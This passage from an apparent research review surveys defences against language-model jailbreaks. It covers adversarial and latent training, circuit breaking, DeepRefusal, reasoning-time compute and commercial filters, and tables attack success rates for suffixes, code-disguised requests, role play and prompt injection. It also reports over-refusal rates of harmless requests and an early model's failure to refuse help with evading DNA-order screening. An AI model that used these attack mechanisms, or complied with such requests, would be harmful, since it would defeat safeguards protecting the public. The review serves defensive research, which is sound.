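$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes an attacker could make to the input without changing the correct output. If three versions of a request have losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, adversarial training trains the model on the version with a loss of 3.

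Developers have to choose the set of changes $\mathcal{T}$ in advance. For images, it can be every change below a certain size, but nobody can list all the ways to reword a request. Zaremba and colleagues compare the situation to whack-a-mole, since developers train against known attacks and attackers then find new ones. Training against attacks is imperfect even for images. One of the largest attempts used about five billion training examples, and its classifier correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary images but only 71% of images under attack.

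Training a language model on attacks tends to help mainly against similar attacks, as Lin and colleagues found when they trained Vicuna with an extra space. The hardened models that Hu and colleagues tested also remained vulnerable to natural text.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four open models extra refusal training, with and without added examples in which a reply begins with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal. Qi and colleagues had used similar examples. The table shows how the added examples changed attack success rates.

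| Model | Reply started with harmful text (in training) | Optimised suffix (not in training) | Request disguised as code (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7% → 3.0% | 62% → 50% | 58.8% → 46.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.5% → 0.2% | 42% → 20% | 0.4% → 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% → 0.6% | 78% → 40% | 77.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 10.0% → 0.2% | 40% → 2% | 73.9% → 73.9% |

The added examples nearly eliminated the failure they resembled. They also made adversarial suffixes, which try to get the model to begin its response by agreeing, less effective on every model, as Qi and colleagues had found. They helped against requests disguised as code only on Llama 3. These results fit the narrow-coverage explanation, although whether the protection extends to other attacks seems to depend more on how an attack works than on how its text looks.

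Extra training on plain requests alone did not reliably widen coverage. On Llama 3, it raised the suffix search's success rate from 24% to 62%.

### Training on activations

Developers can disturb the model's internal numbers during training instead of its prompts, so they don't have to list attacks. Continuous adversarial training alters the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens, and latent adversarial training alters the activations in later layers. Both train the model to refuse harmful requests despite these changes. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model to divert activations that would lead to a harmful answer.

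Xie and colleagues compared two of these methods, latent adversarial training and circuit breaking, on Llama 3. Latent adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffixes from 24% to 2% and of harmful openings from 86.8% to zero, and circuit breaking did about as well. But requests disguised as code, which had succeeded 87.1% of the time, still succeeded 49.2% of the time after latent adversarial training and 45.7% after circuit breaking.

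On Llama 2, continuous adversarial training reduced the success rate of suffixes from 34% to 14% and that of code disguises from 49.0% to 4.4%. Plain refusal training reduced the rate for code disguises even further, to 0.4%, so that drop may have little to do with the adversarial perturbations.

If strange prompts succeed by producing strange activations, this kind of training should protect against many prompts that nobody thought to include. Suffixes seem to work roughly this way, but a request disguised as code may produce fairly ordinary activations that the model doesn't associate with harm, like the held-out task tokens in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

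### Simulating the loss of the refusal direction

Many jailbreaks leave the refusal direction less active, whatever their wording. Xie and colleagues' own method, DeepRefusal, simulates this effect during training. It removes the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction, at random layers and positions, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, an activation $h$ becomes

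$$h' = h - Q\,M\,\hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

$Q$ is drawn once per layer and $M$ once per position, and each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, about a quarter of the activations lose their refusal component. The training data includes replies that start with harmful text, but no adversarial suffixes or requests disguised as code. The table shows results for Llama 3.

| $p$ | Suffix succeeds | Code disguise succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
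|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

DeepRefusal stopped nearly all attempts at two very different attacks that the model had not trained on. If unfamiliar inputs caused the weakness, both attacks should have kept working, so this result points to a more general fault in how the model triggers refusals. DeepRefusal also cut the success rate of code disguises to zero on Llama 2 and Gemma, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral. This may be partly because Mistral's refusals were much weaker to begin with. It answered 36.7% of harmful requests even without an attack.

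DeepRefusal did less well in a later test. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) tried ten other attack types on Llama 3, including role play and several kinds of persuasion. DeepRefusal reduced the attacks' average success rate from 48.3% to 21.8%, so much of the weakness remained. The trained model also refused 48% of a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a computer program.

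### Spreading refusal over more neurons

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko instead propose spreading refusal across more neurons. In current models, refusal depends heavily on a small share of neurons, so anyone who can edit an open model can disable refusal with few changes. They identify the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They then train the model to prefer safe replies while gradually switching off those neurons, starting with the most influential, so that other neurons have to take over refusal. After training, they switch the original neurons back on.

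The training used 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies and 1,000 harmless examples. It included none of the ten attack types in the test. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, with 440 requests per attack type.

| Model | Average of ten attack types | Role play | Claimed expert endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.6% → 13.2% | 20.7% → 6.8% | 66.8% → 16.4% |
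| Llama 3 8B | 48.3% → 17.8% | 36.4% → 15.9% | 60.7% → 18.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1% → 33.0% | 34.5% → 22.0% | 75.5% → 45.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68.8% → 27.2% | 52.0% → 7.0% | 93.9% → 58.0% |

On three of the four models, training reduced the success rates of role play and claimed expert endorsement by similar proportions, or reduced endorsement's more. On Qwen3 4B, role play almost stopped working after training, while endorsement still worked more than half the time. That result could mean that pressure to comply is a separate problem from fragile refusal, but the other three models don't support this interpretation.

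It is also unclear how much switching off neurons contributed to these gains. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested the same training without switching off neurons, but only on Gemma and only against an attack that disables neurons. On a scale from 0 to 1, that attack scored 0.71 on the original model, 0.52 after the ordinary training and 0.23 after the full method. They give no such comparison for the ten prompt-based attacks, so the extra safety examples could account for much of the improvement. Circuit breaking defended slightly better than their method against these attacks, with an average attack success rate of 16.1% on Llama 3.

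### The cost of robustness

If refusal competes with other features for limited room, making a model more robust should make it less capable. The theory of refusal-escape directions also predicts some conflict between safety and usefulness. The measured losses are mostly small and don't closely track the gains in robustness.

DeepRefusal hardly changed Llama 3's score on a broad knowledge test and lowered its score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 72.4%. Plain refusal training, which left the model much easier to attack, lowered the mathematics score further, to 70.5%. On a test of conversation, DeepRefusal lowered the score from 6.89 to 5.94, while plain refusal training lowered it only to 6.27. The clearest loss came from latent adversarial training, which lowered the mathematics score by 15 percentage points. Xie and colleagues report an even larger loss for circuit breaking on Llama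 3, but their knowledge and mathematics scores for it are identical to those for Mistral, which looks like a copying error.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that scores on five general tests fell by at most 3.7 points, and that scores on one of them, a test of truthfulness, rose by 9 to 14 points. Their models refused 1% to 4% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. This may understate how often they refuse such requests, since the training data included other prompts from the same collection.

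Training for robustness may also make a model refuse more harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would be perfectly robust. In the tests of DeepRefusal, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the success rate of suffix attacks by 48 percentage points and added 8.5 points of unnecessary refusals. Raising $p$ further added another 21 points of unnecessary refusals for almost no benefit. Plain refusal training did worse on both measures, since the model refused 39.5% of harmless requests and suffix attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Greater robustness in these models evidently did not require a fixed increase in unnecessary refusals.

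This counts against a simple version of the geometric explanation, in which every gain in robustness reduces capability. A subtler version could still be true, because none of these experiments measured how features overlap, and the loss of capability might grow as a model approaches complete robustness.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also use more computation on a prompt by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. Many of the tests used arithmetic problems. The attacker controlled one part of the prompt, which the model was told to ignore, and tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. It was therefore clear what the model should do and whether an attack had succeeded.

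One attack filled the attacker's part of the prompt with examples of the wrong behaviour. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length, success fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, success first rose and then fell as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

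Reasoning also helped against very strange inputs in another test, where the attacker could insert vectors that corresponded to no token. Without a limit, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the normal length, and a handful of them worked almost every time. When the researchers kept them to the average length of ordinary token vectors, more reasoning made the attack less successful, though it could still succeed with enough vectors. Perhaps reasoning helps because it puts a stretch of fairly ordinary text between the strange input and the answer.

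The results for fluent attacks were mixed. In one test, Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the replies to each request. The scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, forty people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three levels in the middle. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Even so, the testers found 20 successful prompts at every level.

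More reasoning made little difference when the attacker was another language model that repeatedly reworded harmful requests. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how the answers were judged. The rewording often removed the harmful purpose and left a general question that the model's rules allowed it to answer, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and marked it as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but the answers could still help someone with a harmful purpose, which reasoning cannot uncover once the prompt no longer reveals it.

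These results don't support the prediction that deliberation would help most against fluent attacks. Reasoning helped most reliably when the rules were clear, even if the input was very strange. It doesn't reliably settle conflicts between aims, since the dilemmas Liu and colleagues tested succeeded as attacks on reasoning models such as QwQ-32B.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most, because adversarial training has made attacked inputs more familiar to them. When the researchers weakened attacks so that the inputs stayed closer to the training data, less robust models began to benefit too. This is some of the better evidence that unfamiliarity matters, though it includes attacks on images as well as text. It is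 compatible with the tests on inserted vectors if the benefit of reasoning shrinks with distance from the training data but does not disappear.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning also made smaller open models more robust. But when attackers could see the reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

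### Current models and their filters

A commercial chatbot's robustness depends on both the model and the filters around it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so the company can offer it to everyone.

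For cybersecurity, these safeguards include classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, queries on some topics went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

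Someone soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A different jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures the classifier's performance against one known technique, so it does not show that the model itself became more robust.

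The next version, Fable 5.1, also shares its model with a Mythos version, so comparing the two suggests how much the filters lower performance. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than the Mythos version on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

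The underlying model does not necessarily become safer with each release. Anthropic's system card for the 5.1 models reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Adding safety instructions before the conversation improved its behaviour.

Models have become more resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks in Anthropic's tests on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8. A model that resists hidden instructions in code can still be vulnerable to a user who makes a harmful request directly.

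Filters can hide a model's failure to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio, an independent organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help in evading the safety screening of DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. With the filters on, every version blocked all the requests, so an ordinary user would have seen no difference. The requests did not include jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the updated model would resist one.

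*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no input filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt. The paper constructs these models specially for the proof, so the result rules out a guarantee that such filters work for every model, but it does not show how often the filters on current chatbots fail.
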